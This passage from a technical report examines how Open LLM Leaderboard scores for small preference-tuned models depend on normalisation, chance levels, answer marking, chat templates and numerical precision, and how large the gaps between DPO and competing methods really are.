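| BBH | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.003 to 0.008 |
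| MuSR | 1.58 | 0.26 | 0.027 to 0.044 |

The last column shows that one more solved murder mystery adds as much to the average as 29 more right answers on MMLU-Pro. To raise the average by one point, a model that is already above chance must solve about 23 more murder mysteries or answer about 650 more MMLU-Pro questions correctly.

Because the factors differ, normalising can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A solves 12% of MATH and gets 28% on GPQA, while model B solves 7% and gets 32%. On raw scores A is ahead, with a mean of 20.0% against 19.5%. After normalising, A has 12 and 4, for a mean of 8.0, and B has 7 and 9.3, for a mean of 8.2. B's lead of four percentage points on GPQA has grown to 5.3 points, enough to outweigh its deficit of five on MATH. (Hugging Face used a similar example when it launched the leaderboard but got the arithmetic wrong. It turned 52% on a two-option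 test into 0, when the formula gives 4.)

Hugging Face normalised the scores because raw scores hide how hard a multiple-choice test is. MATH and MMLU-Pro looked hardest by raw average, but after normalising the two hardest were MATH and GPQA, and most models of the time scored close to random guessing on GPQA. Normalising makes the average a fairer measure of what models know, but it also gives more weight to raw differences on GPQA and MuSR, the tests on which small models do little better than guessing.

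### How close small models are to chance

For a study of forecasting AI capabilities, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) collected raw leaderboard scores for about 50 models. Four of the small ones appear here, in percent:

| Model | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48 | 49 | 9 | 29 | 38 | 36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 74 | 46 | 17 | 28 | 35 | 32 |
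| Gemma-2-2b-it | 57 | 42 | 0 | 27 | 39 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 57 | 35 | 3 | 28 | 33 | 17 |
| *Assumed chance level* | *0* | *29* | *0* | *25* | *34* | *10* |

Two of these scores are probably poor measures of the models' ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48% on IFEval, far below the 65% to 76% of the versions Meng and colleagues tuned, most likely because of the prompt format. Gemma-2-2b-it's zero on MATH is probably due to the old marking program, since even the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model scored only 1%.

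The 8-billion-parameter Llama model outscored the 1-billion-parameter one by 19 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and 14 on BBH, but by only one on GPQA. If GPQA barely separates models that differ eightfold in size, it is unlikely to separate two losses applied to the same model. On MuSR, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored highest of the four, and the smallest Llama model scored slightly below chance.

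Including larger models widens the range of scores on GPQA and MuSR, but not by much. In a version of Hugging Face's table with results up to February 2025, which includes models of up to 141 billion parameters, raw scores ranged from 21% to 47% on GPQA and from 29% to 60% on MuSR, compared with 10% to 73% on MMLU-Pro.

### Why differences near chance are mostly luck

Llama-3-Instruct-8B-DPO got 324 of GPQA's 1,192 questions right, and random guessing would get about 298. If each of the model's answers was either reliably correct or a random guess, about 35 of its right answers were reliable and the other 289, nearly nine in ten, were lucky guesses.

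A model under likelihood scoring doesn't really roll dice. Given the same prompt, it will choose the same option again, apart from small numerical effects. The luck lies in whether the option it favours for unrelated reasons happens to be the right one. A slight change to the model, such as training with a different loss, can change many of these choices without changing what the model knows. Fifteen more or fewer lucky answers would be unremarkable here, and they would move the GPQA score by 1.7 points, more than half of the model's 2.9. (Calculating such margins properly takes standard errors, which a later section covers.)

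Ratios are especially misleading in this range. In Hugging Face's table, the same starting model scores 5.8 on GPQA when tuned with SimPO and 1.1 when tuned with ORPO. The SimPO score is about five times as high, but the two models got 350 and 308 questions right, a difference of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy.

A model without skill can also score well for reasons other than luck. The old model distilgpt2, with fewer than 1 billion parameters, has 11.2 on MuSR in Hugging Face's table, nearly three times the score of Llama-3-Instruct-8B-DPO. Only one set of correct-answer counts fits its raw and normalised scores. In that set, it got 129 of 250 team allocation questions right, which accounts for almost all of its lead. Guessing would give about 83, so 129 is far too many for luck. It is also hard to believe that such a weak model worked out the best way to assign people to tasks from a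 thousand-word story. More likely, it had some habit, such as favouring options with a certain length or wording, that happened to match the answer key.

### What cutting off at zero does

Setting results below chance to 0 treats good and bad luck differently. Suppose two models guess at random on the murder mysteries, and one gets 54% right and the other 46%. Their normalised scores are 8 and 0, with a mean of 4, although their mean accuracy of 50% is exactly chance.

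This happens separately in each of the 24 subtasks of BBH and the three of MuSR. A program that chose options at random would score about 1.9 on MuSR, 1.7 on BBH and 0.7 on GPQA. Even if it scored 0 on IFEval and MATH, it would average about 0.7 over the six tests. The lowest average in Hugging Face's table was 0.74.

The incorrect chance levels for two of the tests raise scores further. If the true chance level for object placement is 25% rather than the assumed 20%, pure guessing earns 6.3 points on that subtask. On MMLU-Pro, where the true level could be as high as 14%, guessing could earn up to 4.4 points. These errors raise all models' scores by a similar amount, so they matter less for comparing two tuning methods than for judging whether a model can do the task at all.

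The cut also gives the same score to models with different numbers of correct answers. On GPQA, deepseek-moe-16b-chat got 268 questions right, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B got 286 and Yi-Coder-9B-Chat got 295, but all three have a normalised score of 0.

Normalisation can also create differences on MuSR between models with the same number of correct answers. The models thea-3b-25r and thea-c-3b-25r, both with about 3 billion parameters, each answered 250 of the 756 questions correctly, about ten fewer than expected from guessing at the assumed chance levels. Their normalised scores are 3.57 and 1.27 respectively. Thea-c-3b-25r was above chance only on object placement, while thea-3b-25r's correct answers were distributed so that more of them counted towards its score.

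The cut even decided the order of two of the models that Meng and colleagues tuned from the same SFT checkpoint. They used two further losses, CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) for one and RRHF (which trains a model to rank answers) for the other. In Hugging Face's table, the CPO model has the higher raw average, 30.2% against 29.8%, but the lower normalised one, 15.9 against 16.1. The largest swing was on MuSR:

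| Subtask | Chance level | CPO, raw | CPO, normalised | RRHF, raw | RRHF, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 50% | 52.0% | 4.0 | 54.8% | 9.6 |
| Object placement | 20% | 22.7% | 3.3 | 30.5% | 13.1 |
| Team allocation | 33.3% | 33.6% | 0.4 | 26.4% | 0 |
| **MuSR** | | **36.1%** | **2.6** | **37.2%** | **7.6** |

RRHF's lead grew from about one percentage point to five points. If negative scores had not been raised to zero, its team allocation score would have been −10.4, reducing its MuSR score to 4.1 and its overall average to 15.5. CPO would have ranked first, as it did on raw scores. The ranking of these two methods therefore depends on how one subtask is scored, because the RRHF model did worse than guessing on it.

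### Which benchmarks leave a small model room to change

In the worked example, the six normalised scores of Llama-3-Instruct-8B-DPO add up to 136 points. IFEval contributes 67.6 of these, BBH and MMLU-Pro together contribute 58.1, and MATH, GPQA and MuSR together contribute only 10.3. About half of this model's average therefore comes from the 541 prompts of IFEval, even though the six tests are weighted equally.

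IFEval can also determine a ranking almost alone. Five versions of orca_mini_v9, a chat model with 1.2 billion parameters, appear in Hugging Face's table:

| Version | IFEval, normalised | GPQA, raw | MuSR, raw | Average of all six, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v9_6 | 60.9 | 26.8% | 34.0% | 14.4 |
| v9_7 | 56.1 | 27.3% | 35.3% | 12.0 |
| v9_5 | 46.5 | 27.0% | 31.8% | 10.7 |
| v9_5 preview | 39.4 | 26.3% | 33.9% | 9.4 |
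| v9_1 | 36.3 | 25.7% | 33.8% | 8.6 |

The five versions rank in the same order by average as by IFEval. They differ by up to 24.6 points on IFEval but by only 1.6 percentage points on GPQA, and four of the five are below the average chance level on MuSR. About 70% of v9_6's lead over v9_1 comes from following instructions about form, so its higher average in the last column doesn't mean it is better across the board.

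On MMLU-Pro, models of 2 billion parameters or more have a fair amount of room to score higher or lower. They score well above even the highest possible chance level, and the large number of questions reduces the effect of luck. A 1-billion-parameter model at 17% is much closer to chance, especially if the true chance level is near 14%.

BBH has room to show a change in skill overall, but not in every subtask. The Infinistruct model scored near chance on the object tracking puzzles, with normalised scores of 1.6, 0 and 1.1 on the three versions. Any change in its BBH score that reflects skill is more likely to come from puzzles it can already partly solve, such as Boolean expressions.

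MATH differs because a low score there doesn't come from lucky guesses. Llama-3-Instruct-8B-DPO solved 46 problems, and if another method doubled that number, the gain would probably be real, as long as the marking program parsed both models' answers equally well. A loss would be harder to detect, because even if tuning left the model unable to solve any of these problems, its MATH score would fall by only 3.5 points and its average by less than 0.6.

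## How much do scores depend on prompt and answer format?

Changing only the prompt format can move a small model's IFEval score by more than 30 points, and changing the program that marks the answers can more than double its MATH score. Hugging Face saw how much marking mattered when it corrected its own MATH scores. Rounding errors can also move a score by about a point. Any of these effects can be as large as the gap between two tuning methods, so such a gap means little unless the researchers kept every other setting the same.

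### How the old program marked MATH

Until February 2025, a model got credit on MATH only if it ended its answer with a fixed sentence. For the problem with the # operation, it had to write "Final answer is 71. I hope it is correct." The four worked examples in the prompt ended this way. The marking program looked for the sentence, converted the answer in it to a mathematical expression and compared that with the correct answer.

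Hugging Face found that the program failed at every step. One model ended with "Therefore, the perimeter of one of these triangles is $14 + 7\sqrt{2}$ inches", and another with "Concluding he has $\boxed{5}$ cars". The program extracted nothing from either because the fixed sentence was missing. One model did use the sentence, to give the equation $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$, but the program kept only the 0. The program also treated 0.333333 as different from 1/3, and "k = 1" as different from 1.

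Hugging Face had defended the rule in 2024. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes asked why the tuned model did so much worse on MATH than its pretrained version. The leaderboard team replied that the model gave good answers in the wrong format, and that a good model should be able to copy the format of its examples because users often need this. That is reasonable to want, but IFEval already tests whether models follow formatting rules. Requiring the fixed sentence made the MATH score depend on both mathematical ability and format-following, so a reader couldn't tell which was weak.

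### What the re-marking changed

In February 2025, Hugging Face switched to Math-Verify, a more flexible marking program of its own, and re-marked all 3,751 submitted models. On average, a model gained 61 solved problems, or 4.66 points. Llama-3-Instruct-8B-DPO, the worked example in the previous section, had solved only 46 problems under the old marking.

Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box. The largest average gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93). Hugging Face attributes these gains to the old program's poor handling of answers written as sets or matrices. Some models gained nearly 90 points in these subjects.

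The top of the MATH ranking changed completely, with Nvidia's AceMath models taking the lead and models derived from Qwen just below them. The top four models in the overall ranking kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

The old scores could also hide differences in math ability between models tuned with different methods. In Hugging Face's results from January 2025, two 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models, one tuned with DPO and the other with SimPO, both have exactly 0 on MATH. Both score above 40 on BBH, so at least one of them could probably solve some of the 1,324 MATH problems.

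### When better formatting looks like better mathematics

A method that changes only how a model phrases its answers can appear to change its mathematical ability. Suppose two methods produce models that each solve 15% of the problems, but the first model ends 90% of its correct solutions in the required format and the second only 60%. Under the old marking, they would score 13.5% and 9.0%, a gap of 4.5 percentage points caused entirely by formatting.

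Preference tuning could easily produce such a gap. The preferred answers in a dataset like UltraFeedback are replies to ordinary requests, so they don't need to end in the sentence that the old program required. A loss that moves the model further towards those replies may weaken its tendency to copy the examples more than a loss that keeps it closer to the starting checkpoint. The model trained with the second loss would then appear better at mathematics because it had changed less.

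At the leaderboard's launch, Hugging Face noticed that chat versions of models sometimes scored considerably lower on MATH than the pretrained originals. It suspected that tuning had made them too wordy. The old marking program was in use at the time, so part of that loss may have come from the wording of the last line. (Some losses from tuning are real, and a later section deals with them.)

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026), a replication study, traced a published gain to prompt and answer format, although the method it examined wasn't preference tuning. Li and colleagues had proposed using a small extra network, the router, to choose which of a model's layers to skip and which to run twice for each question. The replication used questions from MATH and GSM8K. The original prompt told models to output only the final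 answer, in a box, and showed a box containing the word ANSWER. Qwen3-8B copied that word into the box in 43.8% of its replies. Other models started explaining and hit the 50-token limit before they reached a box.

The researchers then added one worked example to the prompt, the question "What is 1+1?" with 2 in a box. The table gives each unmodified model's accuracy on 10,000 questions:

| Model | Original prompt | With the 1+1 example |
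|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4% | 19.2% |

The example contains no useful mathematics, but it moved Qwen2.5-3B from far behind Llama-3.2-3B to 3.4 percentage points ahead. It also removed the proposed method's advantage. With the original prompt, the router had improved scores only by correcting the answer format, and a single fixed choice of layers did this better. With the new prompt, the router's top choice for every model was to run the layers in their normal order.

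The limit on answer length had a similar effect. With a limit of 50 tokens, a fixed choice of layers raised the larger model Qwen3-32B from 5.6% to 12.6% on the hardest questions, but only because it made the model answer before the cut-off. With 1,024 tokens, the limit that the leaderboard uses for MATH, the unmodified model scored 37.0%.

### The chat template

A chat template is the set of markers that formats a prompt as a turn in a conversation. Developers use one when they tune a chat model, so the model learns to reply after the marker that opens its own turn. Without the markers, the model may continue the prompt as ordinary text instead of answering it.

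On IFEval, the prompt format can matter more than any choice of tuning loss. Yuma42, in *Question*, noticed that the leaderboard listed the 8-billion-parameter model NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated twice, with IFEval scores of 41 and 75. The two runs also used different number formats, but the leaderboard team attributed the gap to the chat template, which only the higher-scoring run used. The averages over all six tests were 21.5 and 27.0. IFEval alone can account for that difference, since a 34-point gap on one of six tests changes the average by 5.7 points.

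The template doesn't always help:

| Model | Test | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated | IFEval | 41 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval, strict prompt level | 44.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH and GSM8K questions, short answers | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | same | 34.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | same | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | same | 20.5% | 2.5% |

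The second row comes from two runs that tanliboy posted in *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a forum thread about that model, possibly with different harness versions. The last four come from Westerhoff and colleagues, who used 200 questions per model and kept the 50-token limit. A chat model that starts with an explanation is unlikely to reach an answer within that limit, so the losses would probably be smaller on the leaderboard's version of MATH. But low scores with the template also occurred on the leaderboard itself. In *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, Etherll complained that a merged Qwen2.5-7B model scored much lower after Hugging Face reran it with the template. The leaderboard kept only the latest run, whether or not that run used the template.

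On likelihood tests, the chat template makes the harness insert each option at the start of the model's turn, so the answer letter appears where a chat model might usually write a sentence. According to EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, the harness also leaves out the space it normally puts between prompt and option when the template is on.

*Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a set of French and English models, reports that some tuned models do better on certain tasks without the chat template. Using the template also doesn't guarantee a natural prompt. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticises the harness's chat version of MMLU-Pro with written reasoning, which puts "Let's think step by step" in the user's message. Qwen 3 models learned to reason between special markers instead, which the harness's format doesn't allow.

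No single format is best for every model either. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) searched for the best prompt wording for two tuned models on a range of datasets and found that it was the same for both on only about 30% of them. But large differences between models can persist when the format changes. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5 models' probabilities agreed with a reference ranking. The chat template greatly increased the margins for two of the tuned models, but tuned models beat their pretrained versions at every size with or without it. Models tuned from the same checkpoint with two different losses differ far less than that, so their order is less secure.

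MMLU-Pro should be among the steadier tests. According to EleutherAI's description of the benchmark, scores varied by about 2% across 24 prompt styles in its creators' tests, compared with 4% to 5% on the original MMLU. Even 2% is as large as many differences between methods.

### Worked examples as separate turns

With the chat template on, the harness can present the worked examples for BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro in two ways. It can put all the examples and the new question in one user message, or it can split each example into a user message with the question and a model reply with the answer. In the second layout, the conversation looks as if the model has already answered several questions in the required format.

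The leaderboard presented few-shot examples as separate turns for all chat models, as its team confirmed when djstrong asked in *Add fewshot_as_multiturn column*. EleutherAI's harness originally required a separate option for this layout but now uses it automatically whenever the chat template is on, so the same command can produce different prompts in old and new versions.

tanliboy's thread shows how much such choices can matter together. It includes four results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test from the first leaderboard, all with the more lenient of the harness's two marking rules:

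| Setting | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 examples, no template | 77.0% |
| 8 examples, no template | 77.8% |
| 5 examples as turns, with template | 82.3% |
| 8 examples as turns, with template, in the style of Llama's developers | 85.4% |

Three more examples added less than one percentage point. Together, the template and the separate turns added 5.3 points, but these runs don't separate their effects. The last setting also changed the wording of the prompt. Meta, the model's developer, had reported 84.5%, so a researcher using the first setting would have underestimated the model by 7.5 points.

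The leaderboard puts a series of worked examples before its BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro questions, which is now an old-fashioned format. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture from RLHF Book, describes such prompts as very rare for tuned models. A method that improves a model's replies to plain requests may therefore have little effect on its answers to these questions.

### Different programs for the same test

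Two programs can test a model on the same questions and still measure different things. In 2023, readers of the first leaderboard noticed that its MMLU score for LLaMA-65B was far below the published one. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that run the test. The one by MMLU's creators compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Stanford's HELM had the model write a letter. The harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text.

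| Model | Letters (original) | Written letter (HELM) | Full answers (harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-7B beat Falcon-7B by 9.7 percentage points with the first program and lost by 0.8 with the third. EleutherAI later changed the harness to match the original, so even "MMLU, measured with the harness" could refer to either of two tests.

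MATH has changed in the same way. The change log in EleutherAI's *MATH*, which describes the harness's general MATH tasks, records that Math-Verify was added as a marking method in February 2025 and that its input changed in August. Ecosyste.ms' *Math-Verify* lists MATH scores of 8.0% with the harness's earlier marking program, 12.9% with Qwen's and 13.3% with Math-Verify, the latter two being more flexible.

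Changing the evaluation program can also change the prompt. The developer sky-fly97 got 15.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one version of the full MATH test in the harness. A maintainer got 48.9% with another version, which imitated Meta's prompt and asked for written reasoning.

Using the leaderboard's own task name doesn't guarantee a matching score either. In the forum thread *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran AceMath-1.5B-Instruct with the latest harness. The results for the seven subjects add up to 392 solved problems out of 1,324, or 29.6%, which the user couldn't reconcile with the leaderboard score. Hugging Face had recommended its own copy of the harness because EleutherAI had not yet adopted all of Hugging Face's changes.

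### Number precision and batch size

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Most people run small models in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1, each small number is too small to change the total, which stays at 1.

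A graphics card makes many such additions for every token, and their order depends partly on how many prompts it processes at once (the batch size). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a model can therefore answer the same prompt differently when it is run alone than when it is run in a batch, even if the model always picks the most probable token. The rounding usually changes nothing, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different.

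Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on scores. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. On MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the standard deviation across configurations was:

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 pp | 0.36 pp | 0.00 pp |
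| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.94 pp | 0.34 pp | 0.13 pp |

FP16 uses as many bits as BF16 but rounds more finely, and FP32 uses twice as many. With a standard deviation of 0.9, two BF16 runs of the same model in different configurations would typically differ by about one percentage point. MATH Level 5 has more than twice as many problems, so its scores may vary somewhat less. Scores vary more for models that write long chains of reasoning, because a changed token can affect more of the text that follows. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the standard deviation reached 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a small set of competition problems.

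Changing the number format also changes the text a model writes. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different answers from BF16 and FP16 on identical hardware. The effect on the leaderboard's scores can still be small. In Hugging Face's table, Calcium-Opus-14B-Elite, a model somewhat larger than those in a typical tuning study, averaged 38.4 in BF16 and 38.2 in FP16. It solved 499 MATH problems in one format and 491 in the other, while its GPQA total changed by one question. Likelihood tests should be steadier, because the model writes no text in which an early difference could grow.

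Rounding can't explain every mismatch between machines. *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, a results page from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, gives 72.9% on GSM8K with five examples formatted as chat turns and the chat template on. The corresponding result in tanliboy's thread was 82.3%. The cause is unclear, but the gap of more than 9 percentage points is about ten times the standard deviation that Yuan and colleagues found for this model on MATH500.

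### Why a copied score is not a fair baseline

Authors sometimes save computing time by taking the DPO score from an earlier paper and running only their own method. This comparison can mislead if only one of the scores was measured with the template. In the two IFEval runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strict scores, combined as the leaderboard combines them, are 52.0 without the template and 77.1 with it. If an author used the first score as a baseline and tested a new method with the template, the method could lower the model's score by 15 points and still appear to raise it by 10.

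A fair comparison needs a new run of the starting checkpoint and every competing method, all with the same harness version, task version, scoring program, template, system prompt, examples, length limit, number format, batch size and hardware. Fixing the last three makes the results easier to repeat, but rounding can still decide between nearly tied choices. For a single run, Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32, which nearly eliminates this problem.

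*Ambient LLMs* (2026), a paper on supervised fine-tuning, is a good example of how to report evaluation settings. It tested every checkpoint once per task with the same setup, and used the chat template from training where a task called for one. MATH used the template and GSM8K used plain text, which is fair as long as every model gets the same treatment. The paper published the commands and listed the number of examples, prompt format, length limit and scoring rule for each test.

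Even with identical settings, a comparison can be unfair if the marking program handles one method's phrasing better than another's. The old MATH program applied the same rule to every model but scored Qwen and DeepSeek models too low. Researchers can check for this problem by counting the answers that the program can't parse. Westerhoff and colleagues reported that count beside every accuracy score. With the original prompt, 99.5% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers had no box.

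## How large are the reported differences between preference-tuning methods?

In eleven published comparisons, the best method beat DPO by a median of 1.7 percentage points on the six-test average. The lead ranged from 0 to 5.7 points, and IFEval usually contributed more to it than any other test. The winning method depended heavily on the starting checkpoint. All scores are raw.

### Two papers with the same four starting checkpoints

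*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares nine methods using the setup of Meng and colleagues, starting from four checkpoints: the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B after SFT, and the developers' chat versions of both. The results table gives one score per method and test, without error bars. Two of the methods are not yet described in this report. SLiC-HF stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a set margin, and adds an SFT term. R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO.

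Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, used the same four starting checkpoints to test a method of their own against six others. SimPER has no settings to tune in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -\,\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)^{1/|y_w|} + \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)^{1/|y_l|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so each term is the geometric mean probability of the answer's tokens. Training raises this mean for the winning answer and lowers it for the losing one.

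Xiao and colleagues also tuned the competing methods. They tried four learning rates, which set the size of each training step, along with each method's own settings. If they ran every combination they list, DPO had 12 attempts from each starting checkpoint, SimPO 48, SLiC-HF 64 and SimPER 4. They reported the best result for each method, without error bars or a row for the starting checkpoint.

The first number in each cell below is the average reported by Liu and colleagues. The second is the average of the six scores in Xiao and colleagues' table. Xiao and colleagues ranked the methods over ten tasks and did not average these six scores themselves.

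| Method | Mistral base | Llama base | Mistral chat | Llama chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 25.4 / – | 31.9 / – | 34.9 / – | 38.6 / – |
| DPO | 26.8 / 25.7 | 33.9 / 31.7 | **34.2** / 28.6 | 38.2 / 34.5 |
| IPO | 26.5 / 24.9 | 34.4 / 30.8 | 34.0 / 28.3 | 38.2 / 33.4 |
| KTO | 28.6 / 26.4 | 34.8 / 32.4 | 34.0 / 30.8 | 37.3 / 33.0 |
| CPO | 26.4 / 25.9 | 32.9 / 32.6 | 33.1 / 30.4 | 38.6 / 34.0 |
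| SLiC-HF | 27.5 / 24.1 | **35.1** / 31.3 | 33.6 / 28.9 | 37.4 / 33.6 |
| SimPO | 26.4 / 25.3 | 34.7 / 32.5 | 33.7 / 30.9 | 37.8 / 34.3 |
| ORPO | **31.6** / – | 34.5 / – | 32.6 / – | 37.3 / – |
| R-DPO | 26.0 / – | 34.4 / – | 34.2 / – | 38.5 / – |
| RRHF | 25.2 / – | 31.7 / – | 33.3 / – | **38.7** / – |
| SimPER | – / **27.4** | – / **34.5** | – / **31.6** | – / **35.4** |

In Liu and colleagues' table, ORPO has the highest average when tuning starts from the Mistral base model. From the Llama base model, SLiC-HF comes first and ORPO fourth. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ORPO has the highest average from both base models. They call the differences between methods "more nuanced" when tuning starts from the chat models, with different methods leading on different tests.

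The table also shows little or no gain from tuning the chat models. All nine methods lowered the Mistral chat model's average score. Only RRHF and CPO raised the Llama chat model's average, by about 0.1 percentage points or less.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that SimPER matches or beats more complex methods. It has the best average rank for all four starting checkpoints. They suggest that SimPER beats SimPO because it lowers the probability of preferred answers less during training. However, some entries in their table look like copying errors. When training starts from the Mistral chat model, DPO and SimPO have identical scores, to two decimals, on all four of the older tasks.

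### DPO against two robust versions

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted a method that would still work when users' preferences differ from those in the training data. Instead of minimising the loss on the training pairs, their methods aim to minimise the worst loss on any dataset that is sufficiently similar. WDPO approximates this with a penalty that grows when small changes to a training example would change its loss a lot. KLDPO gives more weight to the pairs with the highest losses:

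$$\text{weight of pair } i \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on the pair, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal. With $\tau = 0.05$, a pair whose loss is 0.1 above average gets about 7.4 times the weight of a pair with average loss.

The researchers started from Llama chat models of three sizes. For each prompt in HelpSteer2, a public dataset, they generated ten answers and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a pair. At 1 billion parameters, they tried two settings for each robust method and three training lengths for DPO, and matched the robust methods to DPO's best length. They didn't train WDPO at 8 billion parameters because it needs too much computation. The table shows scores in percent for DPO at its best length and for the stronger setting of each robust method.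 The paper has no scores for the starting checkpoints, so those rows use results that Pimpale and colleagues collected.

| Model | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1B, starting checkpoint* | *57* | *35* | *3* | *28* | *33* | *17* |
| 1B, DPO | 48 | 35 | 8 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| 1B, KLDPO | 56 | 36 | 8 | 26 | 32 | 18 |
| 1B, WDPO | 52 | 36 | 9 | 25 | 34 | 19 |
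| *3B, starting checkpoint* | *74* | *46* | *17* | *28* | *35* | *32* |
| 3B, DPO | 55 | 45 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B, KLDPO | 74 | 46 | 19 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| 3B, WDPO | 62 | 45 | 6 | 25 | 36 | 30 |
| 8B, DPO | 62 | 50 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 33 |
| 8B, KLDPO | 75 | 51 | 22 | 31 | 36 | 37 |

Xu and colleagues also published scores for all 39 subtasks. They conclude that, at 1 billion parameters, their methods do better on a majority of subtasks, and that the methods' main strength is improving results across a wide range of them. The majority is narrow, since each of the four robust models beat DPO on 20 to 22 subtasks, lost on 11 to 15 and tied on the rest. All four lost to DPO on object placement and team allocation, two of the three MuSR subtasks.

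At 3 billion parameters, KLDPO scores 19 percentage points higher than DPO on IFEval, but almost the same as the starting checkpoint. The gap seems to exist mostly because DPO made the model much worse at this test. The same pattern appears on IFEval at 1 billion parameters. This reading relies on two sets of scores from separate runs, possibly with different settings. Scores for the starting checkpoint in the paper itself would have removed this uncertainty.

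The researchers also point to KLDPO's strong mathematics results at 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on algebra problems was 42% to 44% with KLDPO and 4% with DPO. The DPO model scored 5% or less in all seven mathematics subjects, possibly because it had lost mathematical ability or had stopped writing answers in a form the marking program could read.

### Typical differences on each test

The next table combines the eleven comparisons in these three papers, four from each of the first two and three from Xu and colleagues. The range is the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tuned models in a comparison. The best method is the one that did best on each test, so it can differ from row to row. The last two columns use only the survey by Liu and colleagues, because the other two papers give no scores for the starting checkpoint. All figures are in percentage points.

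| Test | Range across methods, median (lowest to highest) | Best method minus DPO, median (lowest to highest) | DPO minus starting checkpoint, base models (Mistral, Llama) | DPO minus starting checkpoint, chat models (Mistral, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 10.7 (5.3 to 20.4) | 8.0 (0 to 19) | +7.7, +5.3 | +0.6, −1.8 |
| BBH | 2.1 (1.0 to 5.8) | 1.0 (0.6 to 2.7) | +2.6, +1.9 | −0.6, +0.8 |
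| MATH Level 5 | 1.9 (0.6 to 21) | 1.0 (0.1 to 21) | −2.1, +1.9 | +0.1, −1.1 |
| GPQA | 2.0 (1.6 to 3.8) | 1.7 (0 to 2.0) | −0.3, +3.3 | −2.2, −1.6 |
| MuSR | 4.6 (1.0 to 10.2) | 0.3 (0 to 5.6) | +1.8, −1.2 | −1.5, +0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.0 (1.0 to 4.0) | 1.0 (0 to 4.0) | −1.0, +0.5 | −0.3, +0.3 |
| **Average of six** | **3.3 (1.0 to 6.4)** | **1.7 (0 to 5.7)** | **+1.4, +2.0** | **−0.7, −0.4** |

A lead over DPO of one or two percentage points is therefore normal on every test except IFEval, where leads are usually larger, and MuSR, where DPO is often the best method or close to it. Later sections examine whether gaps of this size exceed sampling error and seed variance. The largest MuSR range, 10.2 percentage points, may result from another copying error, because it depends on a SLiC-HF score of 33.74%, which is also that model's score on GSM8K. Without SLiC-HF, the range in that comparison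 is 4.3 percentage points.

DPO's gain over the starting checkpoint is about as large as the gap between DPO and other methods. DPO raised the Llama base model's average score by 2.0 percentage points, and the best method scored 1.2 points higher than DPO.

### IFEval drives most of the averages

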